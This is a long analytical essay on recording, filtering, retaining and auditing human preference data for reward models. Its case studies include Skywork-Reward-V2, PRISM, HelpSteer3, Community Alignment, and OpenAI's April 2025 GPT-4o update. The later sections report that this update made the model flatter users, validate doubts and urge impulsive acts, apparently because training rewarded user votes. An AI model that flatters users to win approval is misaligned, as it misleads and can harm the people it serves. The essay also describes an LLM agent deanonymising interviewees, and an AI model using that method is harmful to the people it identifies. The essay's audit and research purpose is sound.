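Like the filters that Desai and colleagues studied in pretraining data, each of these steps is an appraisal decision.

| Step | What it valued | Who or what decided | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Permission to reuse | The team | Rule and an account of the sources |
| Cleaning | Valid format, no repeats, fair benchmark tests | Scripts, with some manual checks | Rule |
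| Priority for human checking | A clear answer | Profiles written by language models | Rule and overall shares |
| Human check | A preference the annotator could determine | Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors | Rule |
| Model judging | Consistency with human-labelled examples | A vote among language models | Method and names of the models |
| Reward-model check | Agreement with the gold model | Two reward models, sometimes with the judges | Method and a test on a sample |

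*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes its filtering rules unusually well, but an auditor also needs to know which rule removed a given pair. Skywork's project page lists eight reward models and no dataset. On the paper's Hugging Face page, readers asked whether the team would release the pairs, and no reply appears there. An outsider could download most of the sources again, but would not have a list of the rejected pairs or the gold model used to reject them.

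Djuhera and colleagues handled this better because their published annotations include the reward model's scores for both answers in every pair, which show how close each decision was. They also scored two datasets with a second reward model, an earlier one from Skywork. Its scores were more spread out, and it scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one in more pairs. The choice of reward model can therefore change which pairs a filter removes.

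The filters mostly measured primary value, in Schellenberg's sense. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets, and the model trained on a version of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data scored lowest, averaging 44.8 out of 100. A developer who discarded the least useful data first would start with this data, though Chehbouni and colleagues found much to examine in its labels when they audited it.

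### What selection did to the scores

Selection clearly worked by the team's own measure, an average over benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer. These results come from an early run with 16 million pairs:

| Training data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
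| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected pairs added four points, so they were still useful. When models had done all the filtering, the reversed pairs added only 0.3 points. Filtering seems to have needed human guidance to find wrong labels rather than labels that merely differed from the models' predictions.

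In a smaller experiment, the same human annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team added each set to the same starting data, which alone scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also saw the profile, and to 74.2 when they had the full instructions and tools. The first gain may be noise, because reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The instructions and tools evidently mattered a great deal, but a file of chosen and rejected answers doesn't record them.

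The team also asked people to check samples of the second stage's decisions. These reviewers agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. If those rates held for the whole pool, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million kept labels, and about 1.1 million of the 14 million rejected labels would have been correct.

These scores provide little information about minority views. Liu and colleagues examined several benchmarks and found that most pairs had an obvious winner, so a model loses few points on them when a filter removes every doubtful pair from its training data.

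### Mistakes and minority views

An invented case shows how a minority can disappear. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a long answer to some kind of question, 30% prefer a short one, and each pair has a single label. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all the labels would learn a score difference of

$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The model correctly predicts that 70% of people will choose the long answer. But it still scores the long answer higher every time, so a filter that requires agreement with it rejects every label from the minority. The remaining labels all favor the long answer, and training the next model on them pushes the two scores as far apart as the training allows. If the developer reverses the rejected labels instead of deleting them, the minority's votes are counted as votes for the long answer.

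Whether this happens in practice depends on why labels disagree. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared HH-RLHF's labels with the rankings of eight reward models. All eight rankings differed from the human label in about 7% of pairs, and most differed in a further 19%. Three people then relabeled 160 pairs and explained their choices. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of the cases were plain mistakes, and nearly all the rest came from different criteria, different thresholds or questions of taste.

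The percentages come from small samples, but the difference between them is large. A label is probably wrong if every judge rejects it, but usually not if human judges are split on the pair.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from two datasets with several human labels per pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, after the researchers set aside cases where nobody felt strongly. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Reward models trained in the usual way still predicted clear winners for the pairs annotators disagreed on.

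The second dataset, HelpSteer2, originally appeared without its most disputed pairs or the separate labels. Its creators still had both and supported releasing them, which made the study possible. If they had discarded the disputed pairs as noise, nobody could have checked that judgment.

Other developers do discard such pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a reward-model benchmark, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree, and another 23% because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific. Removal is easier to defend here because its annotators had an explicit criterion for each choice. But they were a small group of PhD students, so their agreement may not hold for a wider group. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) identifies the assumption behind all such methods, that each item has one true label and disagreement merely hides it.

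There is also some evidence that keeping raters' disagreements in the data improves a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Some of this difference could come from having more training data, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers. Raters differed at least slightly on about 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement would have left roughly 260.

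There is still a reasonable case for filtering, because keeping every disputed label also keeps the clicks that reflect no preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues warned about. Liu and colleagues found in early trials that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text format. The problem eased when each pair came with a written statement of what the preference was for. The researchers considered these trials too preliminary for the main paper, but the results suggest that better records can sometimes replace deletion.

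Skywork's filters probably discarded fewer human minority views than one might infer from the numbers, because the team sent every pair with an original human label to the first stage, and the labels it rejected in the second stage came from models. The gold model poses a greater risk because it was trained on labels that favoured clear cases and was then used to judge everything else. About a quarter of the profiled pairs were subjective. When people without AI tools relabelled the gold data, they matched only 76% of its subjective labels, so a different group of annotators could have produced a noticeably different gold model.

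Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences" and that not all the rejected pairs were wrong or useless. They do not report what share of the rejected pairs were subjective. A much higher share than among the kept pairs would be a warning sign, and publishing the figure would not reveal anyone's data.

### Whether a lab can buy the labels again

Archivists who appraise research data often ask whether someone could produce it again. *Archival appraisal of research data*, guidance from Dal Libraries at Dalhousie University in Canada, ranks observations above experimental results because observations usually can't be repeated, while experiments often can. It allows exceptions for experiments that were controversial or slow, or that would be difficult or expensive to reproduce.

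Preference labels seem repeatable, since both answers survive as text and a lab can pay new people to compare them. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a label at between $0.10 and $0.70. Their team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or very roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all, which would cost between $8,000 and $84,000 at those prices. A lab may not need to replace all its labels. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that directs human effort to the hardest pairs. On HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, the method came close to the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels.

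This argument is good if the lab wants training data, but it mostly fails for an audit. New labels would record what other people prefer now, so an auditor could not use them to find out whether the original annotators misread the instructions, or whether one person made most of the choices about a sensitive subject. In HH-RLHF, the annotator's choice also determined how the conversation continued, so repeating the process would require the retired model as well as the same people.

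A human label is closer to an observation, while a label from a model judge is closer to an experiment. If the judge is an open-weight model and the lab has kept the weights, prompt and settings, the lab can run the judgement again and should get much the same result. However, Skywork's judges included hosted models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers can withdraw. After that, nobody can repeat those models' votes, so they become observations too.

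The distinction supports keeping human labels longer than machine labels, but not deleting all machine labels, because rerunning several models on millions of pairs would cost enough to meet the exception for expensive experiments.

### The case against keeping everything

Dorey, Hurley and Knazook (2022), in *Appraisal Guidance for the Preservation of Research Data*, call it "impossible and irresponsible to keep everything". They expect equipment and storage to get cheaper, but not the staff needed to describe data, check it and convert old formats. They also argue that preserving data makes little sense if nobody will ever have access to it.

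For preference data, storage is the weakest part of this case. If a pair takes 8 kilobytes, Skywork's 14 million rejected pairs would need about 112 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A list with 40 bytes per pair, enough for an identifier and a reason code, would need about 560 megabytes. The texts came from public datasets, so Skywork might have needed to keep only such a list, though some of those datasets could disappear.

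Privacy is a better reason to delete data. Liu and colleagues had a language model scan the pool for personal information, and it flagged 28,197 samples. Of these, 4,739 fell into the two most sensitive groups, but more than 93% of those contained only indirect details such as an age or a fictional username. That leaves at most about 330 with direct identifiers. However, the pool is mostly synthetic, and conversations with real users would contain far more. Keeping annotators' separate labels for years is also risky, because someone might identify the annotators from them.

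Old comparisons also become less useful for training as models change and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, as annotators' standards drift. Adding more pairs does little to make up for this. In Skywork's early run, a reward model trained on 1.8% of the mixture, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. A lab has little commercial reason to keep the rest of the pairs, but an auditor who wants to measure drift needs the old labels because they are out of date.

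### A tiered retention rule

A sensible rule would set retention periods according to how hard the material is to replace and how much harm it could do. Records of the selection should be kept longest, since they are small, contain little personal information and are needed to understand everything else. Human labels, including rejected and disputed ones, come next. For pairs that only models have judged, it should usually be enough to keep a reason for every rejection and a sample of the text.

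In the following example, a hypothetical lab gathers 200,000 pairs in three months. The quantities and periods are invented, and legal limits would override them.

| Material | Pairs | What the lab keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, filter rules, approvals and counts of removals | – | Everything | Permanently |
| Pairs with human labels, whether used or rejected | 40,000 | Both answers and every separate label, with coded annotator identifiers | 10 years, then review |
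| Pairs labelled only by models and used in training | 100,000 | Full text, scores and judge versions | While any model trained on them is in use, then review |
| Pairs labelled only by models and rejected | 50,000 | Identifier, scores and reason for all, full text for 5,000 | 3 years, then review |
| Duplicates and broken pairs | 9,000 | Count, rule and date | Text deleted at once |
| Pairs with personal details the lab may not keep | 1,000 | Count, rule and date | Text deleted at once |

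Suppose 40,000 pairs each have three human labels, and the annotators disagree on 12,000 of the pairs. If the dataset keeps only the majority label for each pair, the disputed labels look as certain as the unanimous ones. Keeping all 120,000 labels lets an auditor find the disputed pairs and check whether the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted.

If the lab samples the 5,000 texts purely at random, it may keep too few pairs from rare types of task to estimate the filter's error rate precisely. Suppose the 50,000 rejected pairs fall into ten types of task, and only 500 involve medical advice. A random sample would contain about 50 of these, and an auditor's estimate of how often the filter was wrong about medical advice could have a margin of error as large as 14 percentage points either way. If the lab keeps 400 pairs of each type, the margin falls to 5 points or less.

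That uses 4,000 places. The lab should fill the other 1,000 at random from the remaining rejected pairs, because its list of task types reflects what its staff find interesting today. Jenkinson objected to letting archivists choose for the same reason. Dorey and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for each decision so that later reviewers can see what their predecessors knew. The reviewers at year three would need to know how the lab drew the sample, or they might wrongly conclude from the 400 medical pairs that the filter had rejected medical advice especially often.

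## PRISM and the description of annotators

An auditor can use a coded identifier to tell that the same person gave two labels, but not to learn anything else about that person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also links each identifier to a survey about the annotator.

PRISM recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. About 42% came from Britain or the United States, partly because PRISM includes a sample matched to the census in each of those two countries. Only 1,396 participants rated any models, so 104 profiles have no preferences attached.

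### What PRISM recorded

Participants first answered the survey and then held up to about six conversations, some on a subject of their choice, some about their values and some about a controversy. They wrote the opening prompt, and up to four randomly chosen models replied. Participants rated each reply with a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number. The model with the highest-rated reply continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. Participants scored 68,371 replies from 21 models in 8,011 conversations.

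The release covers:

- For each person: age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, and experience with language models. Participants also described themselves, wrote rules they would give an AI, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality.
- For each conversation: its type, the full text, every score, the finishing time, the duration, ratings of why the participant chose the winner, and written feedback.
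- For each reply: the name and provider of the model. The paper adds the models' settings and the instruction to keep replies to 50 words, which they mostly ignored.

An archivist would probably admire the codebook for separating participants' own words from the researchers' interpretations. Participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways. The researchers sorted these descriptions into nine categories and kept both versions, so a later user can redo the sorting. They also documented two cyberattacks, on 28 November and 1 December 2023, that may have interrupted some conversations. An auditor could exclude those days and check whether the results change.

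PRISM does not, however, record the order in which replies appeared on the screen, so nobody can check whether people favoured the first one they saw. Providers of commercial models may also have added hidden instructions that Kirk and colleagues could not record.

### How the choice of people changes the winner

To rank the models, the researchers turned the scores into head-to-head contests. They imagined a community that starts with one model and repeatedly meets a random challenger, switching with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's final score is the long-run share of time the community spends with it. With only two models, one that won 60% of contests would score 0.6.

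The ranking of models depended on which participants were included. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the United States, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. It also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

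Some of the regional changes may be due to chance. PRISM has only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, and it reports that even random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about which of the top ten models was best.

A second experiment tested how a panel's size and makeup affect how well its choice of model suits other people. The researchers drew panels from the US sample, took the model each panel rated highest on average, and looked at how other people had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model, and panels of men served the whole sample less well than mixed panels did. Panels of 100 white participants served the whole sample at least as well as representative panels did, but left non-white participants worse off. The most popular model won about 45% of the time when it appeared, so no model pleased a majority.

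These panels chose among existing models. Training a new model on each panel's preferences might produce larger or smaller differences.

### A question for the linked data

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether religious people mind refusals less than other people do. About 9% of PRISM conversations included a refusal, and in these, participants chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. That is weak evidence that they disliked refusals, because if one reply in four is a refusal, random choice would avoid it 75% of the time. The scores are better evidence, since refusals scored about nine points lower than other replies after allowing for length and formatting.

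The overall figure could also hide a difference between the groups. If the groups were equally large, both might avoid refusals 73% of the time, or one might do so 90% of the time and the other 56%. A pooled, anonymous dataset would look the same either way. With PRISM, the auditor can match each conversation to the participant's religion and calculate the rate for each group.

The answer would still be rough for any particular subject. Nine percent of the conversations is about 720, and dividing them between two groups and ten subjects leaves 36 for each group on each subject. The margin of error on a rate of 73% would be about 15 percentage points.

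Identifiers also let an auditor count how many people wrote the prompts about a sensitive subject, which HH-RLHF's auditors could not do. In the few cases where a PRISM participant rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once, the scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. A three-point gap between two replies may therefore not reflect a real preference.

### What newer releases disclose

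Two larger datasets appeared in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples from NVIDIA. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons.

| | PRISM | HelpSteer3-Preference | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,396 with ratings | Over 6,400, from 77 countries or regions | 3,603, from five countries |
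| What the paper says about them | A survey profile for each person | Vendors, countries and entry requirements for each pool | Pay, countries, and subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
| Instructions | No definition of a good reply | Detailed guidelines, with extra rules for code and other languages | Choose a preferred reply, after a training phase |
| Repeated labels | Normally one person per prompt | Three to five people per sample, cut to three labels | At least ten people on 2,582 prompts |
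| Reasons | Feedback on each conversation | One or two sentences per label | An explanation for 44% of comparisons |

HelpSteer3-Preference uses repeated labels the most consistently, but Wang and colleagues filtered them heavily. They kept the three labels that agreed most and removed the sample if even those were too far apart. Suppose five people give +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, where a positive number favours the second reply. The filter keeps the first three and rounds their average to +2. Two of the five preferred the first reply, but the remaining labels look almost unanimous. The paper reports very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and acknowledges that this filtering contributed to it.

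The researchers usefully named their vendors. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and coding tasks, tended to give firm judgements, while Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual tasks, hedged more. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. The coding prompts came from the same collection, yet Scale AI's annotators still tended to judge them firmly. This somewhat favours the first explanation, though coding is also a different kind of task.

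Community Alignment lets researchers see how people disagree about the same replies. Ten people are enough to show that a prompt divides opinion but not to measure the division precisely. If seven of ten choose one reply, the share of the wider population who would choose it could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

Its paper also reports that models tend to offer people very similar answers. When the researchers drew four independent replies from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model for four replies with "diverse values" raised this to 60%. No description of annotators, however detailed, can make up for a lack of variety in the replies, because someone with traditional values can't express them by choosing among four secular ones.

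*From Preference Data to Personalization*, an audit from November 2026, examined whether people prefer replies that agree with them. It compared Community Alignment with two datasets that are effectively all in English. Because Community Alignment records language, the audit could repeat the analysis on its English part to rule out language as an explanation for the results. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of these comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, so there was still almost no preference for agreement. An auditor could usually detect language from the text even if it weren't recorded, but couldn't tell an annotator's age or religion from a click.

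### What a profile gives away

PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced the Prolific identifiers with new ones, forbade users to identify anyone, and ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. The software flagged 167 passages that participants had written, and a manual check found no personal details in any of them.

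However, someone can be identifiable without giving a phone number. PRISM has three Sikh participants and five Hindu ones, and a relative or colleague might recognise one of them from their religion, country of birth, age and marital status.

Language models also make it easier for strangers to identify participants. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. In 24 of them, the scientist mentioned published work. Li used a model with web search to look for that work, and it found the work of six scientists. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50 to process. Some of the works found were dissertations, which have a single author and so point to one person. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions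 were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

The same attack would probably succeed less often on PRISM, because its prompts average 13 words, whereas the interviews asked scientists to describe a research project in detail. But the identifier that lets an auditor study one person's choices also links that person's prompts, and each prompt gives an attacker another clue to who they are. The median annotator in Community Alignment held 26 conversations.

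A lab might give annotators a new identifier for each batch. This would make it harder to follow people over time, and it may protect them less than it seems to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split Reddit users' histories into two pseudonymous profiles each and tested whether the profiles could be matched. They conclude that obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms.

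Paid workers also have reason to worry about their clients. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed answers written by language models, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld pay. They relied most often on writing style and unusual speed, neither of which is proof. A client with detailed logs for each annotator could likewise mistake fast reading or frequent disagreement with the majority for cheating. If a platform shared those logs between clients, the annotator could lose work elsewhere.

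### Closure, redaction and supervised access

Archives hold medical files, police records and private letters, and can keep such material without publishing it, for example by closing it for a fixed period. The United States withholds census returns about named people for 72 years, and Britain normally does so for 100.

A closure that long would defeat an audit, because a model may be in use for only a few years. A short closure would do little to protect annotators, since they would still be alive and, as Li points out, identification may get easier as models improve. Closure works better for the list that links identifiers to names. An auditor rarely needs that list, and a vendor could keep it closed, then destroy it once any pay disputes were over and the period for withdrawing data had ended.

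Redaction means hiding sensitive passages in the reader's copy while keeping the original intact. It works reasonably well for the structured parts of a profile, where a lab can replace an exact age with a ten-year band or a country with a region, but less well for conversations. Li recovered some of the details Anthropic had redacted, and removing words from a prompt can also remove the reason for the annotator's choice.

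Supervised access is the best fit. In an archive, a reader may consult restricted papers in a reading room under agreed conditions. For preference data, an auditor could work on a locked computer and take away only totals for groups above a minimum size. The auditor could still find out whether a few people had written most of the prompts on a subject, or whether one vendor's workers had judged differently.

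The difficulty is deciding who should run the reading room. A national archive is separate from the ministry whose papers it holds, but a lab that supervised its own auditors could decide whom to admit and watch what they looked for. The vendor often knows who the annotators are, while the lab has their labels. Combining these records at the lab would reveal workers' identities to the client, which may be the party they least want to have them. An independent custodian could receive the labels from the lab and the profiles from the vendor, but it would need funding and contracts that allow the transfer.

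A reasonable division would be:

| Access | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | Instructions, vendors, pay, numbers of annotators, and totals for each batch and broad group |
| Auditors under supervision | Individual labels with identifiers, profiles, timing logs and conversations |
| Closed to both the lab and the auditors | Names, contact and payment details, and the list linking them to identifiers |

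Annotators would have to agree to this before starting work. PRISM told participants that it would publish their data and gave them 14 days to withdraw it. It also promises to remove a person's entries on request, within 30 days of confirming the person's identity, yet says it will not update the dataset after release. It could keep both promises in spirit by publishing a dated new version that stated how many entries had been removed but not whose, though it could not recall copies already downloaded.

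Deleting identifiers altogether would avoid some of these risks, but it would also disadvantage annotators. In an example from the documentation form *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), annotators cannot withdraw their labels because the dataset's makers have no way to find them.

### Whether a person made the label

All of this assumes that the annotator did the work. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models and warned that they would not pay anyone who did, but they had no technical means of preventing it. They later examined 100 passages by participants and judged that people had written all of them. This suggests that models wrote no more than about 3% of such passages, but only if the researchers could reliably tell the difference, which is a big assumption. A detection program gave one passage an 88.1% chance of being machine-written, while the researchers felt strongly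 that a person had written it.

More recent figures are much higher. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44% of the researchers with relevant experience had noticed such answers, though this is a share of researchers, not workers. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

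These figures concern written answers. Comparable measurements for choices between two replies seem to be missing, and they would be harder to make because a click leaves no text to analyze. HelpSteer3-Preference required a short justification for each choice and banned the use of language models, but a worker who ignored the ban could have a model write the justification as well. The meaning of "human label" also varies, since Skywork allowed its annotators to use AI assistants.

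Custody records could prove that a certain account submitted a label at a certain time and that nobody has changed the label since, but not who was at the keyboard or whether that person had pasted both replies into a chatbot on another device. In Duranti's terms, the label would be authentic but not necessarily reliable. Timing logs would not help detect a program that waited two minutes before answering.

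A lab could estimate the problem for a whole batch by having some annotators work under supervision. Suppose their choices match those of a popular model 72% of the time, while the choices of unsupervised annotators match 84% of the time. If copied choices always match and the two groups are otherwise alike, the copied share $s$ satisfies

$$0.72(1-s) + s = 0.84$$

which gives $s \approx 0.43$. The result would be wrong if workers used a different model, or if supervision made people choose more carefully. But it would tell an auditor how far to trust the batch without accusing any particular worker.

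### What data workers want on record

Direct evidence of what annotators want documented is scarce. In the closest example, members of the workers' union ACMU and the data-rights organisation PersonalData.IO mapped the companies behind data work in Africa between August 2024 and March 2025. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes how participants collected information about the companies from their own knowledge and experience. They then designed a questionnaire together, adjusting its wage brackets to local pay, and jointly wrote the consent form and data-handling plan.

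These workers chose to document their employers, whereas researchers more often ask about the workers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses what papers on language technology report about annotators, including their training, expertise, language and country of residence. One of its rules treats annotators as native speakers if their reported ethnicity matches the language of the task. PRISM asks people directly, which is more accurate and more respectful. A record that reflected the union's priorities would also name each company between the lab and the annotator, and state what the annotator received.

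Workers also know things about the labels that nobody else does. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image labelling, warns that practical knowledge often stays with experienced workers and that companies can lose it when those workers leave. For preference data, this knowledge might include which instructions contradicted each other and how workers chose between two bad replies. A lab could collect workers' notes on these matters at the end of each batch.

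Not every annotator will want to contribute more. In *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), the organisers of annotation workshops with journalists and activists set aside time to discuss how the data should and should not be used. They found that more involvement is not always better, and favoured letting participants choose how much to take part. For commercial labelling, that would mean paying annotators for the time they spend on such notes and letting them decline without losing work.

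## ChatGPT user feedback

Unlike PRISM's participants, people who use ChatGPT may not know that they are annotators, though OpenAI can train on their clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them voted once in a week, they would produce about three times as many labels as HH-RLHF contains.

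A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it doesn't provide the preference pair that the Bradley-Terry formula requires. A developer could instead train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up, and use that probability as a score. Users vote without instructions, so one person may click because the answer was correct and another because it was kind.

The votes also have no natural batches. They keep arriving for as long as the product runs, while the model, the users and the buttons change. OpenAI made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. A lab could start a new batch whenever it changes the model, the interface or the rules about whose votes it may use.

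Votes can misrepresent what readers think because not everyone votes. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, and half like it and half dislike it. If 3% of the pleased readers vote and 1% of the displeased ones do, the log will contain 15 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down, a 75% approval rate. An auditor would need to know how many people saw the answer as well as how many voted.

### The update of April 2025

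OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

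OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) much preferred the longer post of 2 May, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

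In its May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and also included changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

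The weights can decide which answer ranks higher, as they can with UltraFeedback's four ratings. An auditor who had every vote but not the weights could not tell whether training had rewarded candour or flattery.

### Tests and warnings

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour and in an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

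Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' votes and seems to have judged it partly by counting them, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably pass. OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

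OpenAI promised in the April post to revise how it collects and uses feedback, with heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction. In May it promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users opt in to an earlier "alpha" test
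- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The May list covers testing, approval and communication. It does not mention what would happen to the new reward signal.

### Records that would test the explanation

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but an outsider has to take it on trust. Testing it would require these records:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | What OpenAI disclosed in the two posts |
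|---|---|---|
| Who could vote, and who did | Whether a small or unusual group dominated | Only that the votes came from ChatGPT |
| The prompts and answers they voted on | Whether flattering answers won more votes | Nothing specific |
| The model version behind each answer, with dates | Whether the votes concerned older models with different habits | Nothing |
| How OpenAI filtered the votes | Whether it had removed spam, or critical voters | Nothing |
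| The weight of each reward signal | Whether votes could outweigh the primary signal | That the primary signal's influence had weakened, without figures |
| Who approved the new signal, and on what evidence | Whether anyone had considered flattery | That the change had looked beneficial when tested alone |
| Test results and testers' comments | How strong the warnings were | A description, without figures |

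The two posts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. In April OpenAI said that its general method for teaching its models included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In May it said the update had introduced a signal based on those votes. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes in some other way, but an auditor would want to know whether the update brought votes into training or only gave them more influence.

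Even complete records would show only that the explanation was possible. To test it, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the votes and see whether the flattery disappeared. Because it suspected a combination of changes, it would also have to vary the other two it named, memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of the three would take eight training runs. OpenAI reported no such experiment in either post, and it could run one only if it had kept the votes and the settings.

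### Prevention or diagnosis

Better records might have stopped the release. The testers sensed a problem they could not identify, and reading a one-page note about the new use of user votes in training would have given them a reason to look for flattery. A reviewer of the same note might have noticed that the A/B test counted votes too. Staff could also have read a few hundred of the answers with the most thumbs up, much as Argilla found UltraFeedback's scoring error by reading the top-rated answers.

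However, OpenAI's staff could presumably have looked up most of these facts already. They lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule that let testers' doubts delay a launch, and a log of votes would have supplied neither. If the problem came from several changes acting together, any one of them might have looked harmless even when perfectly documented.

Quicker diagnosis would not have helped users much in April either, because OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing what was wrong with the new one. Diagnosis matters more for later updates. If the votes had too much weight, OpenAI should reduce it. If a small group of voters had too much influence, OpenAI should limit how much each person contributes. If memory caused the problem, neither change will help much.

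The records would probably have sped up the diagnosis but not prevented the release, unless OpenAI had also required someone to read them and approve the new signal. Its promise to explicitly approve each model's behaviour partly meets this need, but the approval it described applies to the finished model, and the decision to add votes came earlier.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update, a court ordered it to keep a very large number of ChatGPT conversations as potential evidence in an unrelated copyright case. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles, and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

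In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *Order*, imposed what lawyers call a litigation hold, telling OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

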